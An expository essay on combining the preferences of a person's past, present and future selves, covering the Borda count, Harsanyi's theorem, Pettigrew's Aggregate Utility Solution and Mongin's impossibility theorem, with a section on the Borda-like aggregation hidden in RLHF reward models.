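The Borda count gives points for positions. With three options, a version's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its last gets none. For the retiring man the totals are:

A = 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 10

B = 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 10

C = 4 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

The Borda count gives each option a total for any set of rankings, and totals cannot cycle, so it satisfies Arrow's ordering condition. It also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, but it violates independence. If C becomes impossible because the daughter moves abroad, A and B are no longer tied and A wins by 6 to 3, although every context still ranks A and B as before. If B drops out instead, C beats A by 5 to 4, although C was three points behind A when all three options were available.

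The original tie comes from the gaps between positions. Six contexts put A one place above B, and three put B two places above A, so the two sides balance. Pettigrew defends this use of C because the number of options ranked between two others roughly indicates how strongly someone prefers one to the other. On his holidays the man prefers the coast to his daughter's town, and his daughter's town to the city, which suggests that his preference for the coast is then quite strong.

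Pettigrew extends the rule to uncertain futures by taking the expected Borda score. In his example, two people choose among five careers, and each has two equally likely future selves. Each future self of the first person ranks police work and being a librarian in the same order as the corresponding self of the second, but they place the other careers differently. Being a librarian scores 4.5 and police work 4.25 for one person, while police work scores 3.5 and being a librarian 2.25 for the other. Independence would require both people to rank these two careers the same way.

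Because the Borda count measures strength of preference by gaps in rank, anyone can widen a gap by adding options to the list. Suppose the man adds a second coastal town, slightly worse than B, and every context ranks it just below B. With four options, a first place is worth three points, and B now wins outright, with 19 points to A's 16. If he instead adds a slightly worse flat in the city, A wins by 19 to 13. No context ranks either addition above the original. The Borda count therefore gives power to whoever lists the options, just as an equal average gave power to whoever listed the versions.

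The best-known objection to using the Borda count in elections is that it rewards tactical voting. If the retiring man falsely ranked B last in one of his four working-day contexts, A would win with 10 points to B's 9 and C's 8. If he did so in all four, C, the option he likes least in those contexts, would win with 11 points. Borda is said to have replied that he designed his scheme for honest people. Pettigrew thinks the problem hardly arises between selves, because the rule uses their true preferences and not their reports. A present self who wants to join the police could try to make herself detest books, so that being a librarian falls to the bottom of her ranking, but it isn't clear that people can do this. Pettigrew's reply is less helpful when the evidence consists of reports, as it does for the retiring man, who could exaggerate on a working day because he knows how he will feel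 on holiday.

Pettigrew's main objection to the Borda count, though, is that it is a poor substitute for utilities. In both groups below, the first and third selves rank a above b, and the second ranks b above a.

| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: option a | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First group: option b | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second group: option a | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
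| Second group: option b | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Two groups can have the same rankings even though the average score favours a in one group and b in the other. Any rule that uses only rankings must treat these groups alike. If the scores are available and comparable, ignoring them seems wasteful. If they aren't, the Borda count may be the best guess.

Grades carry more information than rankings but less than utilities. Each version could grade every option as good, acceptable or poor, and the person could then rank the options by their median grades. This method satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that grading changes the problem. The method works only if "good" means much the same to every version. That seems more likely within one life than between strangers, though someone who is always cheerful on holiday may also grade more generously there.

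### The Borda count in preference learning

The Borda count also arises unintentionally in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually fit a score to each answer with the Bradley–Terry model, which Keswani and colleagues also used for the kidney choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the choices also depend on a *hidden context*, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does. A hidden context is anything that affects the choices but that the model does not receive as an input, such as the person's identity, her mood or the instructions she was following.

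Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let r(y) be the score of answer y, and let σ(d) be the model's predicted chance that people choose an answer whose lead is d. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(people choose y over z)

where z ranges over the answers in the comparisons. The right-hand side is y's Borda count, expressed as an average share of the votes. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

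If a developer pooled the retiring man's nine rankings as comparisons, with equal numbers for each pair, the best-fitting model would give A and B the same score and C a score about 0.45 lower. The model can't represent the cycle, so it would predict that he chooses A over B 50% of the time, when he really does so 67% of the time, and A over C 61% of the time, when the true figure is 44%.

This does no harm if the contexts differ only by noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank options by average utility if the deviations from each option's average are independent, have the same distribution for every option and meet a mild technical condition. The two rankings can differ when a few people care a great deal. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme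 for low-income students. Reading about it takes them a little time, but the information is very valuable to the minority. Including it therefore has a higher average utility but a lower Borda count than leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility. For example, Pettigrew's two groups of selves make identical comparisons, so any fixed method of learning from comparisons must give both groups the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

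The researchers also tested a partial remedy on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary scoring model trained on both sets of judgments scored the unsafe answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Their alternative learns a range of possible scores for each answer and uses the low end. One version of this cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

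In later work, Halpern and colleagues say that the hidden voting rule rewards widely acceptable answers and penalises polarising ones, so it can favour bland answers. They add that it is sensitive to near-duplicates, which are common because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the rule can also fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head. If three contexts rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A wins both its contests by 3 to 2, but B has 7 Borda points and A has 6.

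Changing the training method often just changes the voting rule. Some developers reduce each set of judgements to a majority verdict before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues show that this ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which would leave the retiring man with a three-way tie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate scoring model, has the same aggregation problem.

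Nash learning drops scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other answer beats on average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies this method with a voting rule called maximal lotteries. For the retiring man, the rule would choose A with probability 5/9, C with probability 3/9 and B with probability 1/9. A chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times can use such a mixture, but choosing at random is poorly suited to a single decision about where to retire.

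Another approach is to keep the contexts separate. This needs richer data, because comparisons between two answers cannot identify the different types of rater behind them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings of at least three answers are necessary to identify these types. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) models differing raters separately and then combines their rankings with a voting rule that the designers choose openly. Arrow's theorem limits what any such rule can achieve.

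## Weighted averages of utility and the need for a common scale

Pettigrew treats the Borda count as a fallback for people who lack utilities. If the utilities are available, he would average them, which is different from averaging what the selves want to do. Suppose one of a woman's two selves longs to be a pianist and the other a surgeon. Each self thinks she would be bad at both jobs if she divided her working life between them.

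| | Pianist | Surgeon | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Second self | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Equal average | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Averaging the actions gives her the half-and-half life, which both selves think is nearly worthless. Averaging the utilities with equal weights gives that life a score of 1 and each career a score of 5. The half-and-half life loses under any other weights too, because with a weight of w on the first self the careers score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. A compromise can still win if both selves like it enough, as it would under equal weights if both rated the half-and-half life at 7.

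### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, summarise its three conditions. Each version's preferences between lotteries fit expected utility theory, and so do the aggregate's. The aggregate also satisfies a strong unanimity condition: if every version thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, so does the aggregate, and if some version also strictly prefers it, so does the aggregate. Harsanyi's theorem is that the aggregate's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the versions' utility functions:

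W(a) = w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired. The proof by Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, depends on finding pairs of lotteries between which every version is indifferent. The woman's two careers show how this works. Add a fourth option, unemployment, which both selves rate at 0, and consider a lottery with a 10% chance of life as a pianist, a 10% chance of life as a surgeon and an 80% chance of unemployment. For the first self its expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, and for the second self it is also 1. Both selves are therefore indifferent between the lottery and the half-and-half life, so the aggregate must be indifferent too. Since the aggregate follows expected utility theory, and its utility for unemployment can be set at 0,

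W(half of each) = 0.1 × W(pianist) + 0.1 × W(surgeon)

If we write W(pianist) as 10w₁ and W(surgeon) as 10w₂, then W(half of each) = w₁ + w₂. The two selves each rate half of each at 1, so this is the weighted sum of their ratings. Similar lotteries determine the aggregate's utility for any other option.

The theorem doesn't determine w₁ and w₂, so it doesn't settle which career the woman should choose. It also doesn't require a common scale, because adjusting the weights can offset any change of unit. For example, doubling all of the second self's utilities and halving w₂ leaves the aggregate unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the versions agree about the probabilities, and conflicting beliefs make aggregation much harder.

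*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts a long argument among economists over the theorem's ethical meaning and whether it allows for fairness. With equal weights, a coin toss between the two careers has an expected score of 5, the same as either career for certain. Many people would think the toss fairer because it gives each self a chance, but an aggregate that follows expected utility theory can't rank the toss above both careers. This objection is probably weaker for selves than for strangers, since the self who loses the toss and the self who wins it belong to the same person. In the dispute over ethical meaning, Amartya Sen and John Weymark denied that utilities derived from choices between lotteries must measure how good an outcome is for someone. If they don't measure this, their sum needn't measure what is good for the whole person.

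### The Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew calls his own rule the *Aggregate Utility Solution*. It changes the usual formula for expected utility in one place, replacing the agent's utility for each outcome with a weighted average over her selves:

V(a) = Σ P(s, if a) × [α₁U₁(a and s) + α₂U₂(a and s) + … + αₙUₙ(a and s)]

Each state s now includes a description of how the person's values develop. U₁ to Uₙ are her past, present and future utility functions in that state. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can differ from one state to another. P stands for her present probabilities only, because Pettigrew thinks a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what she knows about her beliefs at other times.

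He applies the formula to Aneri with invented numbers. Her present self rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, her later self will rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. If she gives her present self a weight of α, her later self a weight of 1 − α, and her past selves no weight, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7. The police self's low rating of conservation has no effect, because that self won't exist if Aneri becomes a conservation officer.

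The answer can depend on how much detail the states contain. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. He should adopt her if the states specify only whether he becomes her parent, but not if they also specify whether she is an introvert, because his beliefs about her and his feelings about introverts will change together. Pettigrew proposes describing the states so fully that no past, present or possible future self cares about anything left out. This makes the rule consistent, though few people could write such a description.

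### The dominance argument for averages

Someone could also combine utilities by taking their median or geometric mean. Pettigrew's case for weighted averages begins with the *principle of minimal mutilation*, that an aggregate should be no further than necessary from the attitudes it combines. A proposed aggregate is bad if another set of scores is closer to every self's scores. He illustrates the principle with three friends choosing between the cinema and darts.

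| | Cinema | Darts | Distance from group scores of 6 and 1 | Distance from group scores of 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose someone proposes group scores of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts. Raising the score for darts to 4 brings the group closer to all three friends, so the proposal fails.

These distances are Euclidean: square the difference for each option, add up the squares and take the square root. Pettigrew needs to show that this is the right way to measure how far apart two people's values are, and he does so with five conditions:

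- *Extensionality*: the distance depends only on the pairs of scores, not on which option each pair belongs to.
- *Agreement invariance*: adding an option to which both people give the same score doesn't change the distance.
- *Difference supervenience*: for a single option, the distance depends only on the gap between the two scores, and grows continuously with it.
- *Separability*: if Xavier and Yasmin are equally far from Zola on some options, and Xavier is closer to her on the rest, then Xavier is closer to her overall.
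- *The badness of order-reversing swaps*: if two people rank a pair of options in the same order, swapping one person's scores for the pair moves them further apart. Two such swaps have the same effect if the gaps between the scores are the same.

The first four conditions are compatible with many measures, including the sum of the absolute differences. Marcello D'Agostino and Valentino Dardanoni proved that adding the condition about swaps leaves only Euclidean distance and measures that always rank distances in the same order as it does. For example, suppose Anya scores four sports at 10, 7, 4 and 1, and Ben scores them at 8, 4, 6 and 2. They agree about the order of the first two sports and of the last two. The squares of their differences add up to 18, and swapping either Anya's first two scores or her last two raises this to 42. The absolute differences add up to 8, but swapping her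 first two scores raises that total to 10 and swapping her last two raises it to 12, so this measure violates the condition.

The last step is a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's. If a proposed aggregate is not a weighted average of the selves' scores, some other set of scores is closer to those of every self, whereas any alternative to a weighted average is further from the scores of at least one self. On a graph with the cinema on one axis and darts on the other, the weighted averages fill the triangle whose corners are the three friends' scores. The point (6, 4) lies inside the triangle, and (6, 1) lies outside.

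Without the condition about swaps, one could measure distance by absolute differences, and the argument would no longer rule out the half-and-half life. Suppose an aggregate scores each career at 0.5 and the half-and-half life at 1. The absolute differences between this aggregate and each self add up to 10, as they do for the equal average. No aggregate can be closer to both selves, since they are 20 apart. So a rule that recommends a life both selves rate at 1 out of 10 does as well on this measure as averaging. Pettigrew's reason for the condition is that a measure of distance should reflect how much two people agree about the order of options. That explains why a reversal should count as bad, but it is less clear why reversals with equal gaps must always be equally bad.

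Pettigrew concedes that one attractive feature isn't enough to justify a rule, because mathematicians have proved that no rule has every attractive feature. He therefore checks weighted averages against Arrow's conditions. Weighted averages always respect unanimity. They have no dictator as long as no self gets all the weight, and they satisfy independence if the weights don't depend on how the selves rate other options.

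But the dominance argument doesn't exclude a dictator, because giving the present self all the weight also produces a weighted average, and no alternative is closer to every self. Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) objects that the theory puts no rational constraint on the weights except that they add up to one. Her example is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he won't want it when he retires. The formula can recommend either choice, depending on the weights. Pettigrew offers further considerations about which weights are reasonable, but as Burri says, people could add many others. She thinks the formula is most useful as a check on decisions people have reached in other ways. If no set of weights can justify a choice, as with the half-and-half life, they should find out why.

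### Measuring strength of preference

The dominance argument assumes that everyone's utilities are already on a common scale, since otherwise the distances between them have no meaning. But each self's utilities have to be measured before they can be compared, and for this Pettigrew uses a standard method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. A person's worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and her best gets 10. The utility of any outcome in between is set by the gamble between best and worst that she thinks is exactly as good. If she thinks a certain trip to Italy is exactly as good as a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the trip has a utility of 7.5.

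On Pettigrew's realist view, such gambles are one way to measure the strength of a desire, which also shows in how much someone hopes for an outcome and how disappointed she is to miss it. The measurement can be wrong, for instance when someone badly wants a thing but won't take risks for it.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that measuring utility with gambles goes wrong in many of the cases that interest Pettigrew. The method assumes that chances have no value apart from the outcomes they may lead to. But mountaineers value climbing partly for its dangers, and would not value a safe version in the same way. Randell thinks the same is true of many choices that change people's values. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and if she doesn't, her pride in that depends on the risk having been real. If Randell is right, gambles will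 give such a life the wrong utility even before anyone tries to compare selves.

Even if we measured each self's utility perfectly, we wouldn't know how one self's unit compares with another's, and doubling the later self's numbers changed the result for Aneri.

### Empathy

Harsanyi's own solution used what he called empathetic preferences. Aneri can ask herself whether she would rather be her present self working in conservation or her later self working in the police. She can also ask which gambles between two such pairs of self and outcome are as good as a third pair. If her answers are consistent, a single utility function represents them all and puts both selves on one scale. Her ranking of the outcomes for any one self must match that self's own ranking.

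Harsanyi was thinking of comparisons between people, and empathising with other versions of oneself is usually easier. But it may fail in the hardest cases. Pettigrew isn't sure he could judge whether losing his job now would be worse than seeing his child lose a job if he became a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make such comparisons before they have had the experience that changes them.

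Another difficulty is that people make different comparisons. Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same empathetic preferences if they were rational and fully informed. Greaves and Lederman reject this, and show that combining different people's comparisons leads to a problem like Arrow's. Aneri could face the same problem if her present self and her police self disagree about which of them is better off, because she would need a rule for combining their comparisons before she could combine their preferences. She could accept only the comparisons on which they agree, but Greaves and Lederman show that, if opinions differ enough, this makes a great many lives impossible to compare. They think someone who relies on empathetic preferences should give up independence of irrelevant alternatives instead.

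Their companion paper, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), is more pessimistic about the whole approach. It argues that the approach must either contradict people's preferences about their own lives, leave most lives incomparable, or accept strange claims about how preferences make one life better than another.

### The zero-one rule and the menu

The zero-one rule sets a common scale without relying on empathy, by giving each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. It assumes that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad for them and everyone's best is equally good. Pettigrew objects that this makes utilities depend on imagination. He describes Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrible things that could happen. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome, with utility 0, and this raises his utilities for other outcomes, such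 as having a lemon ice cream, even though he wants the ice cream no more than he did before.

Restricting the rule to the available options avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose two selves rate options A and B, and then a third option, C, becomes available.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1, original scores | 4 | 0 | −12 |
| Self 2, original scores | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Self 1, zero-one scores without C | 1 | 0 | |
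| Self 2, zero-one scores without C | 0 | 1 | |
| Self 1, zero-one scores with C | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Self 2, zero-one scores with C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without C, options A and B tie at 1 each. With C, self 1's scores range over 16 points, from −12 to 4, so B is now 12/16 of the way up her scale. B wins by 1.75 to 1, although neither self wants C and neither has changed her mind about A and B. Self 1 loses influence over the choice between A and B because C would be terrible for her. If the original scores were already on a common scale, A should win by 4 to 3 whether or not C is available.

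Peitler and Schlag accept this sort of dependence and argue that it is often reasonable. They borrow an example from the economist David Pearce, in which someone must choose between two outcomes, x and y, for five small children. Four of the children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth, who will die under x and recover under y, prefers y. Comparing x and y with outcomes in which one of the other children dies shows how little the four have at stake, even if nobody can bring those outcomes about. In the table, C similarly shows that self 1's preference for A over B is small compared with what she could lose.

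The available options can matter too. In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two.

Peitler and Schlag turn this into a pair of theorems. They begin with five axioms:

- *Rationality*: the aggregate's preferences between lotteries fit expected utility theory.
- *Strong Pareto*: this is the unanimity condition from Harsanyi's theorem.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging two people's preferences doesn't change the aggregate.
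- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the aggregate ranks the options on the menu doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about options outside it.
- *Menu independence*: removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the aggregate ranks the others.

No rule satisfies all five. Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken each of the last two in turn, using the idea of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set of others if nobody thinks it better than everything in the set or worse than everything in it. This means that each person thinks it as good as some lottery over the set, though the lottery can differ from person to person. Option C is not comparable to A and B, because self 1 thinks it worse than both. It would be comparable if self 1 rated it at 2 and self 2 rated it at 1.

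Their first theorem keeps independence but weakens menu independence, requiring the ranking to stay unchanged only when comparable options are removed. Only one rule then satisfies the axioms. It puts each person's utilities on a zero-to-one scale set by the menu and adds them up. Under this rule, A and B tie when C is unavailable, and B wins when C is available.

The second theorem keeps menu independence and weakens independence, so the aggregate may depend on options outside the menu unless they are comparable to the rest. The only rule that satisfies these axioms also adds up zero-one utilities, but it sets the scale using all possible options, available or not. If C is possible and no other possible option falls outside either self's range, B beats A by 1.75 to 1 even when C is unavailable. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or eight for two selves.

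The proofs start from Harsanyi's theorem and use the other axioms to fix the weights. Peitler and Schlag consider options that are each the best for one person and the worst for everyone else. The pianist's and surgeon's careers are an example if they are the only two options. Swapping the two selves' preferences would have the same effect as swapping the names of the careers, so anonymity requires the aggregate to be indifferent between them. This is possible only if both selves have the same weight on the zero-one scale. Adding comparable options doesn't change these weights.

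Anonymity is a natural axiom for citizens but more questionable for selves. It gives the present self no more say than any other, and it gives a part of a life more influence if that part is divided into more selves. The zero-one scale also assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to every self. Someone who is passionate at twenty and easily pleased at seventy might reasonably deny that.

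Other choices of unit lead to other rules. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that Harsanyi's sum and the zero-one sum both add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. The unit can change which policy gives the higher total, as an example of Peitler and Schlag's shows. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, and the government is considering a ban on separate prices, which would lead to a single price of $30. Economists usually measure the benefit to buyers by how much more they would have been willing to pay. In dollars, the students' benefit would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 and the adults' would rise from $61,250 to $80,000, so the ban would raise the total. On a zero-one scale, where 1 is the benefit each group would get if the product were free, the students' benefit would fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults' would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. If the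 groups are the same size, the ban would lower the total on this scale.

### Fixed points and fixed intervals

One could look for things the selves agree about instead of assuming that everyone's best outcomes are equally good and their worst equally bad. Pettigrew takes this idea from the philosopher Jacob Ross, who wrote about people who don't know which moral theory is true. Two theories of rights may differ on torture and killing but assign the same values to outcomes in which nobody violates any rights. Two such outcomes with different values are enough to put both theories on one scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

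Pettigrew shows that Aneri's feelings about things like chocolate and vanilla ice cream can't serve as fixed points like these, though they seem to qualify because joining the police will change how she feels about conformity but not about ice cream. A complete description of an outcome includes her job, and her police self will value every life in the police more than she does now, whatever ice cream it contains.

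Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help. Suppose present Aneri rates life with chocolate ice cream at 4 if she is a police officer and 7 if she is a conservation officer, and thinks the two jobs equally likely. Her expected utility for chocolate is 5.5. Her police self rates the same two lives at 8 and 5 but knows which job she has, so her utility for chocolate changes to 8 even though her taste for it stays the same.

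If Aneri always likes a life slightly better with chocolate ice cream than with vanilla, and by the same amount, this difference sets a common unit. One can rescale the police self's utilities until the difference is as large for her as it is for present Aneri. But this doesn't set a common zero, because adding 100 to all of the police self's utilities would leave every interval the same.

### Why the zero matters

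When the same selves exist whatever the person chooses, the zero makes no difference. Suppose someone adds β to all of the second self's utilities. The weighted sum for option a becomes

α₁U₁(a) + α₂[U₂(a) + β] = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + α₂β

Every option gains the same amount, α₂β, so the ranking stays the same. This is no longer true when the options create different selves. In the next table, each of Aneri's possible later selves rates only the job that brings her into existence.

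| | Police officer | Conservation officer |
|---|---|---|
| Present Aneri | 2 | 6 |
| Her later self in the police | 7 | |
| Her later self in conservation | | 6 |
| Equal average | 4.5 | 6 |
| Equal average after adding 4 to the police self's utilities | 6.5 | 6 |

Conservation wins by 6 to 4.5. If the police self's zero moves so that all her ratings rise by 4, she rates police work at 11, and police work wins by 6.5 to 6. Her ranking of outcomes and the gaps between her ratings stay the same. The extra 4 points count only towards police work, because the police self doesn't exist if Aneri chooses conservation. Any increase of more than 3 points reverses the result.

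Greaves and Lederman distinguish two sorts of comparison between people, which correspond to the unit and the zero. A *unit comparison* is about gains and losses, such as that a donor's loss of five dollars is much smaller than a child's gain from having a mosquito net. A *level comparison* is about how well off people are, such as that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Unit comparisons are enough for a fixed group of selves, but Aneri also needs a level comparison. Pettigrew builds one into her story, because without something like it the 7 in the table would have no meaning.

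### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's solution is to compare a change over time with a difference at one time. Aneri's later self may be able to judge that police work has risen in her estimation by exactly as much as she used to prefer one outcome to another. Write U₀ for her earlier utilities and U₁ for her later ones. If x is the outcome whose value has changed, and she used to prefer y to z by the same amount, then

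U₁(x) − U₀(x) = U₀(y) − U₀(z)

Once her earlier utilities have numbers, this equation gives U₁(x). A second judgement of the same kind, about another outcome, gives a second point. Two points fix both the zero and the unit, as they do on a thermometer. If a fixed interval, such as the one between chocolate and vanilla, has already set the unit, one judgement is enough.

Suppose present Aneri rates police work at 2 and work as a prison officer at −3, so she prefers police work by 5 points. If her later self judges that police work has risen by that amount, she rates it at 2 + 5 = 7, as in the table. If she judges that it has risen by 9 points, she rates it at 2 + 9 = 11.

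Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably make such judgements, because they don't have to measure the absolute strength of any desire. But they must compare a present desire with one they remember, and their new values may affect how they remember it. A police officer who loves her job may find it hard to recall how little the idea once appealed to her, or may exaggerate her old reluctance to make a better story.

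Timing is a more serious difficulty, because Aneri has to choose before she joins the police, when she has experienced only one of the two sets of values. She can ask police officers who began with values like hers, or try to imagine the change, but imagining it requires the same empathy that Pettigrew thought unreliable in Harsanyi's proposal. With equal weights and a rating of 6 for conservation, police work has the higher average only if its value to her will rise by more than 8 points, twice the gap between her present ratings of the two jobs.

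## Versions that differ in beliefs or in patience

Aneri's selves disagree about what matters but not about the facts, so she could use one set of probabilities for all of them. But people's beliefs and patience also change with mood, age and company. Differences in either can cause problems for averaging, even if all the utilities are on a common scale and nobody disputes the weights.

### Two averages that give opposite advice

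Pettigrew describes a couple deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, but the example works equally well for two moods of one woman. The film may be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. On weekdays she is 75% sure it is a biopic, which she would enjoy, and she would hate a drama. At weekends her beliefs and tastes are both reversed. In both moods, staying at home has a utility of 0.

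| | Chance of a biopic | Utility of a biopic | Utility of a drama | Expected utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday self | 75% | 3 | −5 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 |
| Weekend self | 25% | −5 | 3 | 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 3 = 1 |
| Equal average | 50% | −1 | −1 | 1 or −1 |

Both selves expect a utility of 1 from going, so both want to go, and the average of their expected utilities is also 1. But if the woman averages the beliefs and the utilities separately, each film gets a utility of −1, so she should stay at home. Economists call the first method *ex ante*, because it judges options before the uncertainty is resolved, and the second *ex post*, because it judges outcomes afterwards. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a society can accept both criteria under risk, where everyone uses the same known probabilities, but not under uncertainty, where people use their own probabilities.

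Unequal weights help only if they are very unequal. If each self has the same weight for her beliefs as for her utilities, separate averaging recommends going only when one self has more than about 85% of the weight.

Separate averaging violates the unanimity condition, since it keeps the woman at home when both selves want to go out. Averaging expected utilities satisfies the condition, but, oddly, she then goes out only if she doesn't know whether the film is a biopic or a drama. If a friend tells her which it is, the average falls to −1 in either case and she stays at home, so both selves would rather she didn't find out.

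*Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos 2017) treats this as a conflict between unanimity and *statewise dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is better however the facts turn out. The paper proposes a compromise that mixes the two kinds of average, which would give the woman another weight to justify. If she mixes the 1 and the −1 from the table, she should go when the average of expected utilities gets more than half the weight.

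### Mongin's impossibility theorem

A simple argument shows why it is difficult to find a rule that satisfies unanimity and still produces a single set of beliefs and utilities. Suppose that only the weekday self cares about prize X and only the weekend self cares about prize Y. A ticket pays X if the film is a biopic. The weekday self thinks this ticket is exactly as good as a 75% chance of X in a fair lottery, and the weekend self doesn't care about either. Both selves are indifferent between the ticket and the lottery, so by unanimity the aggregate should be too. The aggregate must therefore put the chance of a biopic at 75%, unless it gives X no value.

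Now suppose the ticket pays Y instead. The weekend self thinks the ticket is exactly as good as a 25% chance of Y, and the weekday self doesn't care. The aggregate must therefore put the chance of a biopic at 25%, unless it gives Y no value. It can't use both probabilities, so it has to give no value to what one of the selves cares about.

Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) proved a much more general result. The theorem assumes that the preferences of every individual and of the aggregate fit Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which people may reasonably hold different probabilities. If the aggregate only has to follow strict preferences that everyone shares, the only rules that work are dictatorial. If it also has to satisfy the stronger unanimity condition from Harsanyi's theorem, no rule works, because the aggregate would have to reflect other people's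 preferences whenever the dictator was indifferent.

The theorem requires technical conditions, roughly that no individual's beliefs or utilities are a combination of everyone else's. It also has exceptions when all the probabilities or all the utilities are identical. The two prizes help to explain these exceptions. With identical probabilities, both tickets give the same chance of a biopic, and with identical utilities, no prize matters to only one self.

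The ranking that comes from averaging expected utilities satisfies unanimity, so by Mongin's theorem it generally can't fit expected utility theory. Pettigrew argues that this is a problem even though the ranking belongs to a collection of selves rather than a single agent. Such a ranking must break one of the standard axioms of rational preference, and he holds that any set of preferences must satisfy these axioms to be coherent, whoever holds it. The example of the woman who wants to see a film only until she learns which film it is supports his argument.

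### How the description changes the verdict

The philosopher Matthias Hild discovered another fault in separate averaging: its recommendation can depend on how an outcome is described. Suppose the woman describes the outcome of going out simply as "seeing *Washington*". Both selves give that outcome a utility of 1, so the average is 1 and she should go. If she describes it as seeing either a biopic or a drama, the average is −1 and she should stay at home.

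More detail can reverse the verdict again. Suppose the film may be long or short, and the selves have these views about a biopic:

| | Chance that a biopic is long | Utility if long | Utility if short | Expected utility of a biopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday self | 90% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weekend self | 10% | 4 | −6 | −5 |
| Equal average | 50% | 3 | 3 | |

The expected utilities are the same as before, but a biopic now has an average utility of 3 whether it is long or short. A drama also has an average utility of 3 if the selves' views about it are the mirror image of their views about a biopic. The woman should therefore go after all. Going scored 1 with no detail about the film, −1 with its type specified, and 3 with its type and length specified, whereas averaging expected utilities gives 1 in all three cases.

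Hild (2001) showed in *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* that nearly every rule that pools beliefs and utilities separately has this instability. If the rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's choice between two options can reverse infinitely many times. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) point out in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* that each individual's own preferences stay the same throughout, so the reversals come entirely from the aggregation.

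### Is the agreement spurious?

Defenders of separate averaging reply that the two selves don't really agree about going to the cinema. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) called this *spurious unanimity*. People share a preference because the differences in their beliefs and the differences in their values cancel out. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

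Pettigrew defends the same idea with other examples. In one, two historians search separate archives for two documents that would together prove a controversial theory. Each finds one document but thinks the other historian has probably found nothing, so both consider the theory very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities also makes the theory very unlikely, although their combined evidence proves it.

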